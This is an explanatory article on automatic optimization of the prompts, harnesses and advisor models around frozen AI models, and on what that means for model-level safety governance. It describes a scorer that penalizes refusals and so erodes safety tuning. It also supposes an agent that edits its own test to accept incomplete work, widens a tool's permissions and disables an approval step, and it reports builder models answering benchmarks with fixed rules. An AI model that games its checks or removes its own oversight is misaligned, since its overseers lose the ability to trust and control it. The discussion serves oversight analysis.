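# Optimizing the software around a fixed AI model: capability, risk and oversight

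## What an outer loop around a fixed model is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training and then usually leaves alone. A model whose weights no longer change is called a frozen model. The software around a frozen model can still change a great deal. It includes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, the notes that carry over between sessions, and the code that checks its output and sends it back for another try. Engineers have always adjusted this software by hand, but since about 2025 researchers have increasingly used an automatic procedure, called an outer loop, that proposes a change, scores the result and keeps whatever scores better. An outer loop can make an AI system more capable, or turn it toward a different purpose, without changing the model's weights.

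Qwen3.5-9B is a fairly small model that anyone can download and run. If someone asks it in a chat window for the cheapest schedule for a set of factories with given shipping costs, it replies with a short program meant to compute the answer. If that program contains an indexing error, the answer is wrong and the exchange is over. The same model can also run inside a second program that executes its code, returns the error message and prompts for a repair. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, measured what this adds on 2,634 such problems from nine benchmarks. With a single attempt, the model averaged 46.47% across the benchmarks. Inside the surrounding program, called OptiCycle, it averaged 65.21%.

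OptiCycle is a simple loop. It keeps a Python session open so that the model can fix one constraint without rebuilding everything, and each new prompt contains the original problem and a short summary of recent actions and their results. The run stops when the model submits a valid answer or the budget runs out. The model never sees the answer key, so its only feedback comes from running its own code. The loop gave the smallest models little or no help. A version with 0.6 billion weights scored below 0.1% with or without it.

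### Weights, safety tuning and the harness

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights determine which function it is. Training updates the weights, while ordinary use only evaluates the function repeatedly, one token at a time.

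Developers train a model first to predict text and later to follow instructions. The later training includes safety tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. Safety tuning also changes the weights, making the model more likely to refuse certain inputs. The weights therefore determine how the model tends to respond to each possible input, but not which inputs it receives.

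Liu quotes a definition of the harness from V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." The model can only produce text, so the harness acts on its requests. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as one for a web search, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives a fuller inventory, dividing the harness into eight components and illustrating them with a web research agent. Planning code breaks the question into stages and determines when to stop. Memory holds the source list and working notes. The tools are web search, a page reader and a PDF extractor, and standing instructions tell the agent to prefer primary sources. A sandbox, meaning an enforced technical boundary, limits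 it to certain websites and one project folder. Permission rules make it ask before submitting a form. Checking code compares the final claims with the cited pages, and a runtime saves progress and retries failed requests. The paper separates the sandbox from the permissions because either can fail while the other holds. For example, an agent can delete the wrong files without leaving its sandbox.

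Many writers use "scaffold" or "scaffolding" to mean much the same thing. The explainer site AISafety.info defines scaffolding as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities, excluding anything that alters the model's internals.

The boundary between model and harness is less clear than the definitions suggest. Liu points out that the familiar chat products are themselves harnesses, with web search, code execution and memory, so a published score for "the model alone" may have been measured with the model inside its maker's harness. Gertler and colleagues note that developers now also train models together with particular harnesses, so the weights are partly fitted to those harnesses.

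### The two loops

Let W stand for the frozen weights and C for everything changeable around them. The working system is the pair S = (W, C). Training adjusts W, and can be called the inner loop. The outer loop holds W fixed and looks for the surroundings with the highest expected score:

$$C^{*} = \arg\max_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \tau \sim \mathrm{run}(W,\,C,\,x)}\big[\,J(\tau, x)\,\big]$$

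Here x is a task drawn from some collection D, and τ is the full record of one run, including its prompts, tool calls and outputs. The scorer J, which may be a test, a reward or a judge, turns that record into a number. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) states essentially this objective for a system that automates the search. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, also treats an agent as a model paired with a harness.

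Methods for climbing toward C* differ, but *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the same three parts in every method that evolves a lasting piece of text or code: a proposer that produces candidates, an evaluator that scores the resulting agent, and a selector that accepts candidates with higher scores. If no candidate qualifies, the current harness stays.

In their experiment, Luo and colleagues carried out one turn of this loop by hand. They built a second harness, OptiState, in which the model first writes down the problem's variables, objective and constraints, and can revise them as it works. On Qwen3.5-9B, this raised accuracy from 65.21% to 67.52% but used 84% more tokens. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy from 65.49% to 65.00%. A selector based only on accuracy would keep the change for Qwen3.5-9B and drop it for Qwen3-8B, while one that penalized token use heavily enough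 would drop it for both. The best C therefore depends on both W and J.

An outer loop changes what the next run starts from. OptiCycle's own cycle of running and repairing code happens inside C and leaves C unchanged when the task ends, so it is not an outer loop.

The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent for searching through text and images, shows both loops in one project. The team improved the model by updating its parameters. Separately, with the model frozen, it revised the harness in repeated rounds of diagnosing failures, proposing and implementing a change, running a small trial and then running a full evaluation. Papers don't all use these terms the same way, though. *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "inner loop" for running a candidate harness on tasks to collect its scores, which does not involve training the main model.

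The formula refers to an expected score, and a real loop sees only a sample. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, work out how much this matters. Suppose a search tries K candidates in each of T rounds and tests them on m fresh tasks per round, with scores between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's true gain falls short of its measured gain by more than

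$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}}$$

Certifying a measured gain of five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 5,300 fresh tasks per round when there are 20 rounds with two candidates each. This is a worst-case bound, and real comparisons often need fewer tasks. But on a test set of 50 or 100 tasks, a harness could easily score well by luck.

### The scorer sets the objective

The developer's intentions appear in the formula only through W, as tendencies to respond in certain ways. J sets the direction of the search, so whoever chooses J chooses the objective. If J counts a refusal as a failed task, a harness that elicits fewer refusals scores higher, and the loop will keep it even if no one intended to weaken the safety tuning.

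Even small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the output. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a harness in which one agent designs web pages and another grades them on four written criteria. Telling the agents that the best designs are "museum quality" pushed the pages toward a particular look, which the engineer had not fully anticipated. The grading agent worked during the run, so it was part of C, and the engineer had used scored examples to calibrate it to their own preferences. A later harness from the same project built whole applications and included an agent that tested them. The engineer read the tester's logs, found cases where they disagreed with its judgment, and edited its prompt over several rounds until the grading seemed reasonable. In doing so, the engineer ran an outer loop by hand and served as the scorer, J.

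Preventing candidates from changing J matters for the same reason. Otherwise the easiest way to raise the score would be to make the grader more lenient. In the scheme of Wei and colleagues, a candidate harness may rewrite its own internal critics but not the final scorer. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model proposes edits to its own harness, while the evaluator and the weights stay fixed.

A fixed scorer can still omit relevant constraints. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that selection can then keep updates whose safety assumptions do not hold in new conditions. The survey presents this as a possible mechanism and does not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. That seems to be as much as the formula alone can support, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

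### Four processes that look alike

Much writing on "self-improving" AI runs together several processes that differ in what they leave behind.

The most transient of these is extra computation at answer time. A system can sample 50 answers and take the most common one, or let the model reason for longer. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this test-time scaling and note that it typically leaves no lasting change after the model answers. In contrast, a rewritten harness keeps its new prompt or checking code for the next task and for every user of the system.

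A trained controller is a separate model, usually much smaller, that steers the frozen one. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes an advisor that reads each request and writes advice, which is added to the large model's input. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the advisor according to how well the large model did. The method requires only sending text to the large model and reading its reply. In Turbo Harness, a nine-billion-weight editor, trained in a similar way, writes one patch to the harness for each new task. Both methods update only the controller's weights, which are part of C in the notation.

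Training during use is different because it changes W, so the system no longer has a fixed model at its center. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) makes the same distinction, between agents that carry their state in the harness and agents that update weights as they go. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), for example, the model works on a single hard problem and trains on its own attempts at it. Niu and colleagues count prompts and memory as part of the model's "state," together with its internal layers, so in their terms a rewritten prompt and a weight update can both be test-time learning. That grouping is reasonable for studying how systems adapt, but it hides the distinction that matters for oversight, because anyone with access to a model can rewrite a prompt, while changing W requires some way to modify the weights.

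### The assumption at stake

Most safety practice at AI companies focuses on the model. Before release, the developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, adds safeguards and protects the weights from theft. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this model-level governance, meaning measures informed by a model's capability profile. This approach assumes that the profile depends primarily on training computation and data. In the notation, it assumes that risk can be assessed from W.

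No one can test W by itself, however. An evaluator tests (W, C₀), where C₀ is the evaluator's own harness, and draws a conclusion about (W, C) for every C that somebody might build later. That conclusion is sound if W performs nearly as well with C₀ as it will with the best harness others build, or if the developer leaves a margin for the difference. Goemans and colleagues argue that building such a C₀ is becoming harder.

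They use "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model, and distinguish three kinds. Inference gain comes from more computation at answer time. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and groups of cooperating agents. Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the developer never had, such as classified data or government expertise. Their example of a systems gain is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also count fine-tuning a model for a narrow use as a systems gain. Fine-tuning changes W, so the category is somewhat wider than what an outer loop around a frozen model can do.

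One objection is that the base model still constrains everything built on it. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and the near-zero scores of the smallest Qwen models also support the objection. They answer that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as the generally accessible level rises, even if the best models still set the ceiling. They want to supplement model-level governance, not replace it. The objection doesn't defeat this position, because they don't claim that the model no longer matters.

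### In what sense the loop is unmonitored

Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can track these resources to see which companies are scaling up. Some legal duties also depend on how much computation is used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

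A change to C, which may be an edit to a text file, triggers nothing of the kind. Wei and colleagues point out that harness updates need no retraining, produce no new version of the weights, and work on proprietary models that the user reaches only through a paid interface. Usually there is no training run for a regulator to notice, and no filing or model release to mark when the system became more capable.

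Unmonitored changes to a harness can still be traced. Prompts and code are easier to read and compare than weights, commercial harnesses carry version numbers, and the AI Act requires technical documentation and event logs for systems it classes as high-risk. But Gertler and colleagues find that no enacted law prescribes a common record of which harness a model ran in and how that harness changed.

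Such changes can also happen during a run, because coding agents now write parts of their own harnesses. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might not look alarming on its own, and documentation written when the product shipped wouldn't cover any of them.

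## Automatic search for better prompts and agent software

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 jobs for an AI agent to carry out through a command line. One job is to count the tokens in part of a dataset and write the number to a particular file. In the experiments for *Self-Harness*, the model MiniMax M2.5 explored the dataset at length and stopped without writing the file. Its standing instructions had told it to start by finding the smallest relevant edit. An automatic search changed this to working out which output the task required and creating a first version as early as possible. With the new instructions, the same model computed the count, wrote the file and read it back before stopping.

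A human engineer could have made that edit after reading the logs. The search made it by following a fixed procedure, and most searches of this kind follow some version of the same one:

1. Start with a working harness, often a very plain one.
2. Run the frozen model inside it on a batch of tasks that a program can score.
3. Save each score together with the full record of the run, called a trace.
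4. Show the failures to a proposer, which is itself a language model, and have it write a change.
5. Run the changed harness on a batch of tasks.
6. Keep the change if it satisfies an acceptance rule, and otherwise discard it. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 separates this from blind trial and error. The proposer can see in the trace that, for example, the model never wrote the file, whereas a score of zero shows only that the run failed.

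### From wording to whole programs

The first searches changed only the text of prompts. In 2023, developers mostly wrote prompts by hand as long templates of instructions and examples, adjusting them until the results looked right. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a framework in which the developer declares only the inputs and outputs of each model call. A compiler then generates the prompts and tunes them for quality or cost. MIPROv2, a later optimizer in the same framework, drafts instructions and worked examples for each call, then scores combinations of them to find a good one.

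In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the optimizer also reads the failures. GEPA runs the current prompts on three training tasks and collects the traces, the scores and any text the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads all this and rewrites one prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same three tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.

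A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck. GEPA instead records which prompts did best on each validation task and picks the next one to revise from these, favoring those that lead on many tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore be chosen if it is the only one that solves certain difficult tasks. On four benchmarks with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

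The resulting prompts are long and specific. In a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, the starting prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first result. The evolved prompt explains that the first search usually covers only part of what the question asks about, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

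Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights according to its scores. Qwen3-8B averaged 45.2% across six benchmarks before optimization, 48.9% after reinforcement learning and 54.9% with GEPA's prompts. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 scored runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. On competition mathematics, the model scored higher with reinforcement learning (38%) than with GEPA (32%). The reinforcement learning updated only a small set of added weights, but they report a similar result when they trained the whole model.

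They also searched for prompts that made the model fail, which required reversing the score but not redesigning the optimizer. Each prompt had to keep the task description and all the information needed to solve the task. The winning prompt included a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its replies with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of the answer.

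Prompt search changes the prompts but not the program around them, so the system still makes the same calls in the same order. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) uses this limit to distinguish prompt optimizers from searches over whole harness programs. A whole-program search can add a checking step, change what the system looks up, or remove a call.

### Meta-Harness

In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues searched over whole Python programs, usually of 100 to 1,000 lines. Each program determines what the model sees, what to store and when to call the model again. The search aims for the highest expected reward with the model fixed, the same objective that defines C*. When prompt length also matters, the search keeps every program that no other program beats on both accuracy and length, and the experimenter can choose among them afterwards.

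Earlier optimizers gave the proposer little information. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation in GEPA's largest setting produces about 8,000 tokens of material. That may be enough for improving a prompt, whose effect shows up quickly. But a harness that stores the wrong thing in memory may cause a failure many steps later, and a summary can easily leave out the link between the error and the failure.

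Meta-Harness therefore gives each tested program its own folder containing its source code, scores and complete traces. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so the proposer is a coding agent that can search files. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.6 model. In the Terminal-Bench search, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round. About 41% were earlier programs and 40% were traces.

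The loop around this agent is deliberately simple. It has no rule about which earlier program to build on, and the agent may make a small edit or start from scratch. A short instruction file specifies where the agent should write and what it must not touch. After the agent writes candidate programs, a quick test removes any that do not run, and a separate script scores the rest. The agent sees results on the search tasks but never on the final test set. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

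The traces mattered most. In a search for text-classification harnesses, the median candidate scored 34.6% and the best 41.3% when the proposer had only code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median to 34.9% but lowered the best score to 38.7%. With the raw traces, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%.

The results varied a good deal between the three kinds of task.

In text classification, the model GPT-OSS-120B had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions from their products. It received labeled examples one at a time and could store them. After trying 40 harnesses, the search selected one that averaged 48.6% on test items, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness, while using less than a quarter as much context. Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where accuracy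 rose from 29% to 45%. On chemistry, the selected harness did slightly worse than ACE. On nine datasets not used in the search, it scored 73.1% against ACE's 70.2%. The selected harness lists every permitted label, shows one relevant example of each, and then places very similar examples with different labels side by side.

For olympiad mathematics, the search produced a program that looks up worked solutions in a collection of about 535,000 problems. The program sorts each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and uses a different lookup rule for each. On 200 new problems, five models averaged 34.1% without lookup and 38.8% with the program. That was only 0.7 points better than the 38.1% average from an ordinary lookup method, which fetches the five most similar problems using a standard embedding model that compares texts by meaning.

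Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the hardest case because several teams had already tuned harnesses for it by hand. With Opus 4.6 as the frozen model, the automatic search produced a harness that scored 76.4%. Terminus-KIRA, the strongest harness it started from, scored 74.7%. The best hand-built harness, ForgeCode, scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the automatically found harness scored 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next best. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so these scores probably overstate the new harness's performance somewhat. The researchers did check its code for answers specific to particular tasks.

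The log of the Terminal-Bench search shows how the proposer used its records. Its first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself. They scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting harness. In the third round, the proposer noticed that both failures shared the new prompt and concluded that the model had been deleting files it still needed. It tested the bug fixes with the old prompt, which scored only 1.1 points below the starting harness. Three more attempts to change the control logic or the prompt also failed. In the seventh round, the proposer instead added only a command that runs at the start and lists the available files, programming languages and memory in the first prompt. This winning change took about 80 lines of code and helped on 7 of the 89 tasks, mostly ones that needed unusual software.

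The scores suggest that a few hours of automatic search can match careful engineering by specialists, and sometimes beat it by a few points. The large gains came where the existing harnesses were weak.

### Models that edit their own harness

The proposer in Meta-Harness was one of the strongest models available. *Self-Harness* tested whether a search can work without such a strong proposer. The same frozen model attempts the tasks and then proposes edits to the harness it is running in.

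A weaker model has more trouble making sense of raw logs, so the system around it does some of the sorting. It labels each failed run with what the checker finally rejected, which agent behavior was involved and how that behavior contributed. It groups runs only if their labels match exactly, so two timeouts with different causes stay separate. The model receives a summary of the main groups, a list of the parts of the harness it may edit, and notes on earlier attempts. It then writes several different edits, each small and aimed at one kind of failure.

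The acceptance rule is strict. The researchers divided the tasks into two sets and showed the model failures from only one of them. Let Δ₁ be the change in the number of passed tasks in the set the model learned from, and Δ₂ the change in the other set. The system accepts an edit only if

$$\Delta_1 \ge 0,\qquad \Delta_2 \ge 0,\qquad \max(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) > 0$$

An edit fails if it gains ten tasks in one set but loses one in the other. If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them.

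The researchers tried this with three models on 64 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported bugs in real software, and 180 from AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated consumer apps. The percentage of attempts that passed rose in all nine combinations:

| Frozen model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
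| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

Scores rose on both sets of tasks, but the second set was used in deciding which edits to keep, so it is not an independent test.

The edits are mundane and differ between models. After 50 tool calls, MiniMax M2.5 gets a message that it appears to be stuck and should take the smallest remaining step. Qwen3.5 is instructed never to repeat a failed command unchanged. GLM-5's jump on AppWorld came from two rules. The first requires it to read every page of a list before changing any records, because it had been reading only the first page. The second requires it to return an empty answer when a task asks for an action and not for information. The first rule would help in any app, while the second partly teaches GLM-5 how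 to end a task in this benchmark. Either way, GLM-5 was capable of solving 85% of these tasks, but it solved only about half that many with the plain starting harness.

A year earlier, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) had let agents rewrite much more of themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Practical systems can't produce such proofs, so Zhang and colleagues used scores on coding benchmarks instead.

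The first agent was a frozen model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second model reads the parent's log from a failed task and suggests one general improvement. The parent then receives the suggestion as an ordinary programming task on its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

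The chance of picking agent i depends on the share of tasks it solves, αᵢ, and on how many working offspring it already has, nᵢ:

$$p_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four offspring. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.05. Weak agents are therefore unlikely to be chosen as parents, but they always have some chance. This mattered in practice because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

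After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The frozen models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones do far better on such tasks, so the size of the change matters more than the final score. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages. They had also begun making several attempts and having another model choose the best.

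Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the archive, each agent could build only on the latest one, and the SWE-bench score reached just 23.0%. With the archive but with the original agent making all the changes, it reached 39.0%. So about 19 of the 30 points gained did not depend on improved agents making the changes. Improvement in the agents' ability to make changes accounts for at most the remaining 11 points, which is a real contribution but not runaway self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues write that the underlying model's abilities limit the method.

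The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

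### A strong model builds for a weaker one

If a weak model can improve its own harness, a strong model can presumably improve it more. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. The researchers gave a "builder" model a workspace with instructions, a script for calling a weaker "target" model, and 195 questions with answers. The builder could write any program around the target, test it on those questions and revise it. Afterward, a person ran the program on the full set of 3,900 questions, nearly all new to the builder.

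The questions came from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which test whether a model can work out what people believe or want. The answer to a typical question depends on whether a character saw something change. On its own, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the four. In the builders' harnesses it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat the starting score. The best run, with GPT-5.5 as builder, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 93.9% in a harness that human researchers had designed for such questions.

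Five builders also made harnesses for a second target, Gemini-3.5-flash, which was much stronger to begin with. The average scores show how far each pairing got:

| Builder | GPT-5.4-mini (48.8% alone) | Gemini-3.5-flash (76.1% alone) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 81.3% | 87.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 71.3% | 88.1% |
| Grok-0.1 | 56.3% | 78.0% |

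The weaker target gained more from every builder, with an average gain of 26 points against 11 for Gemini-3.5-flash. Its score never fell on any of the four benchmarks. Gemini-3.5-flash's score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, generally where it already did well and the extra prompts and rules interfered.

The builder's ability and the amount of reasoning it did both made a large difference. Harnesses built by Opus 4.7 at its lowest reasoning setting brought GPT-5.4-mini to 71.1%, and those built at its highest setting brought it to 85.6%. The number of testing rounds had almost no relation to the final score. GPT-5.4-mini also gained 17 to 22 points from harnesses it built for itself, so a strong builder is useful but not essential.

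The builders largely produced code that answers the questions itself. The more questions a harness answered by fixed rules, without relying on the weaker target model's reasoning, the better it tended to score. In one of Opus 4.7's runs, rules answered nearly every question and the score was 87.9%. One of the four benchmarks generates its questions from templates, and GPT-5.5 found rules that answered all of them correctly. It is a stretch to say that the target gained an ability in such runs. Qian and colleagues reply that spotting this kind of structure is part of a builder's skill and should not count as cheating. That seems right as a measure of the builder, but it leaves open whether the system would understand the characters in an ordinary story. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that are hard to answer with simple rules, such as those about what one person thinks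 another thinks a third believes.

Someone who only wants a task done has little reason to care whether the model or the program around it does the work. The usual way to pass ability from a strong model to a weak one is distillation, which changes the weak model's weights by training it on the strong model's output. Here the builder instead put the ability into about a thousand lines of Python, and the program no longer needs the builder to run. A person with brief access to a strong model could therefore keep using part of its ability with a small model on their own computer after the access ends, and a test of the small model alone would not reveal this ability.

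This route works only for skills that a builder can turn into explicit steps, and a safety-tuned builder may refuse if the purpose looks harmful. Results on puzzles about people's beliefs are also very weak evidence of how much of a dangerous skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, would transfer.

### Costs, and transfer to other models

Searching over prompts is cheap. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 in total running GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini on six benchmarks. In Qian and colleagues' study, the builders typically tested their work only five times on the 195 sample questions.

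Searches over whole programs take more computation, mainly because each candidate has to attempt many long tasks. Lee and colleagues describe a typical Meta-Harness search as about 60 programs over 20 rounds, taking a few hours. *Self-Harness* ran each candidate twice on every task, or 128 runs per candidate on Terminal-Bench and 360 on AppWorld. Its smallest model ran locally on four Nvidia H200 chips, and the other two ran through paid services. The Darwin Gödel Machine was the most demanding: one SWE-bench search took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call "significant API costs."

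On these figures, an individual can afford a prompt search, and a small company could probably afford a harness search. The Darwin Gödel Machine came from university researchers and a startup, not a frontier developer. Training a small model is not expensive either. Agrawal and colleagues used one high-end chip to train theirs and others to generate the runs. The larger difference is that training requires access to the model's weights, which a harness search does not need.

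A good set of tasks may be harder to find. Lee and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 examples that are hard for the starting harness and can be scored quickly and automatically. Software bugs and mathematics problems with known answers suit this well, but work that only an expert can judge, or that takes weeks to show results, does not.

Prompts and software found by a search on one model often improve other models too. Agrawal and colleagues tuned a set of prompts on Qwen3-8B and then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts tuned on it directly. Lee and colleagues selected their mathematics harness using only GPT-OSS-20B, and it helped all four of the other models they tried, though the gain was 8.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano and only 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini.

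In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, how much an evolved agent helped other models varied widely. Zhang and colleagues evolved one agent on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ran it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model solved 59.5% of the tasks, up from 19.0% in the original harness, a larger gain than the search had achieved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini improved the scores of the two Claude models by barely more than one point each. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot result hardly supports that.

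Mukherjee and Tanjim ran the broadest check. They developed harnesses on a small Claude model and tested them, unchanged, on 12 models from four families. The harnesses beat every rival method on eight of the 12 models, on a combined measure of accuracy, safety and token use. Three of the four exceptions were GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which already reason at length before answering and did better with DSPy's shorter prompts.

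## Small models trained to direct a fixed one

Prompt and harness searches produce text and code that a person can read, but an outer loop can also store what it learns in the weights of a second, smaller model that directs the frozen one. *How to Train Your Advisor*, the paper that introduced Advisor Models in October 2025, includes a simple test in which five users each want book and film reviews of a certain length that the prompt never states. For a user who wanted ten words on *Frankenstein*, the untrained advisor made up a preference for detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended 8 to 10. Its only feedback during training was a score for how close the frozen model's reviews came to each user's preferred length.

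In each round of training, the advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same request, and the frozen model answers the request once using each piece. Reinforcement learning then makes the advisor more likely to write the kind of advice that led to above-average scores.

Let φ stand for the advisor's weights, x for the task, a for the advice, y for the frozen model's response and R for the scorer. Training looks for

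$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; a\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x),\; y\sim p_W(\cdot\mid x,\,a)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

This is the outer-loop objective again, with φ as the only part of C that changes. The direction in which to adjust φ is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a\mid x)\big]$$

The frozen model's probabilities, p_W, do not depend on φ, so their derivatives with respect to φ are zero. Ordinary paid access to the frozen model is therefore enough to train the small one.

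### What a trained advisor adds

The Advisor Models experiments focused on tasks that frontier models had probably seen little of in training. One task was to calculate a person's tax bill from the full filing instructions. Another was to translate Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English. The experiments used chrF to score translations by their similarity to a reference translation, and a human expert scored 51.6 on this measure. In a third task, an agent had to fix bugs in a Python library in as few steps as possible.

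Training an advisor on 200 examples can take 32,000 calls to the frozen model, which would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. The researchers therefore trained each advisor with a cheap model and then paired the advisor with a stronger model without further training.

| Task | With the model used in training | With a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes (accuracy) | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% → 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% → 85.6% |
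| Kalamang (chrF) | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Bug fixing (average steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |

The tax result is the most striking, but it comes from only 25 test cases. On Kalamang, GPT-5 was already close to the human expert, so it had little room to improve. In the bug-fixing task, the trained advisor saved steps without reducing the share of bugs fixed.

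Advice from an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax task to 52.0% and cut the share of bugs that Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed from 61.2% to 52.6%. The gains therefore came from training the advisor, not merely from adding a second model. The prompt optimizer GEPA, given the same number of scored attempts, did not improve on the frozen model alone in either the tax or the Kalamang task.

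An advisor works better than a fixed prompt when each case needs something different. In a version of the review test with 100 users, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 out of 1 alone, 0.63 with every user's preference listed in the prompt, and 0.85 with a trained advisor. Advisors also worked with models from other companies. An advisor trained with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the five-user test raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 0.43 to 0.84.

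The method has limits. Training an advisor brought no significant gain on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that the frozen model already handled well. Training the main model directly also works better where its weights are available. On Kalamang, direct training raised Qwen2.5 7B from 31.2 to 42.4, while a three-billion-weight advisor raised it to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from direct training. The researchers also tried letting the frozen model request advice, but frontier models rarely did, so in practice the harness has to deliver it unasked.

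### Choosing settings and writing patches

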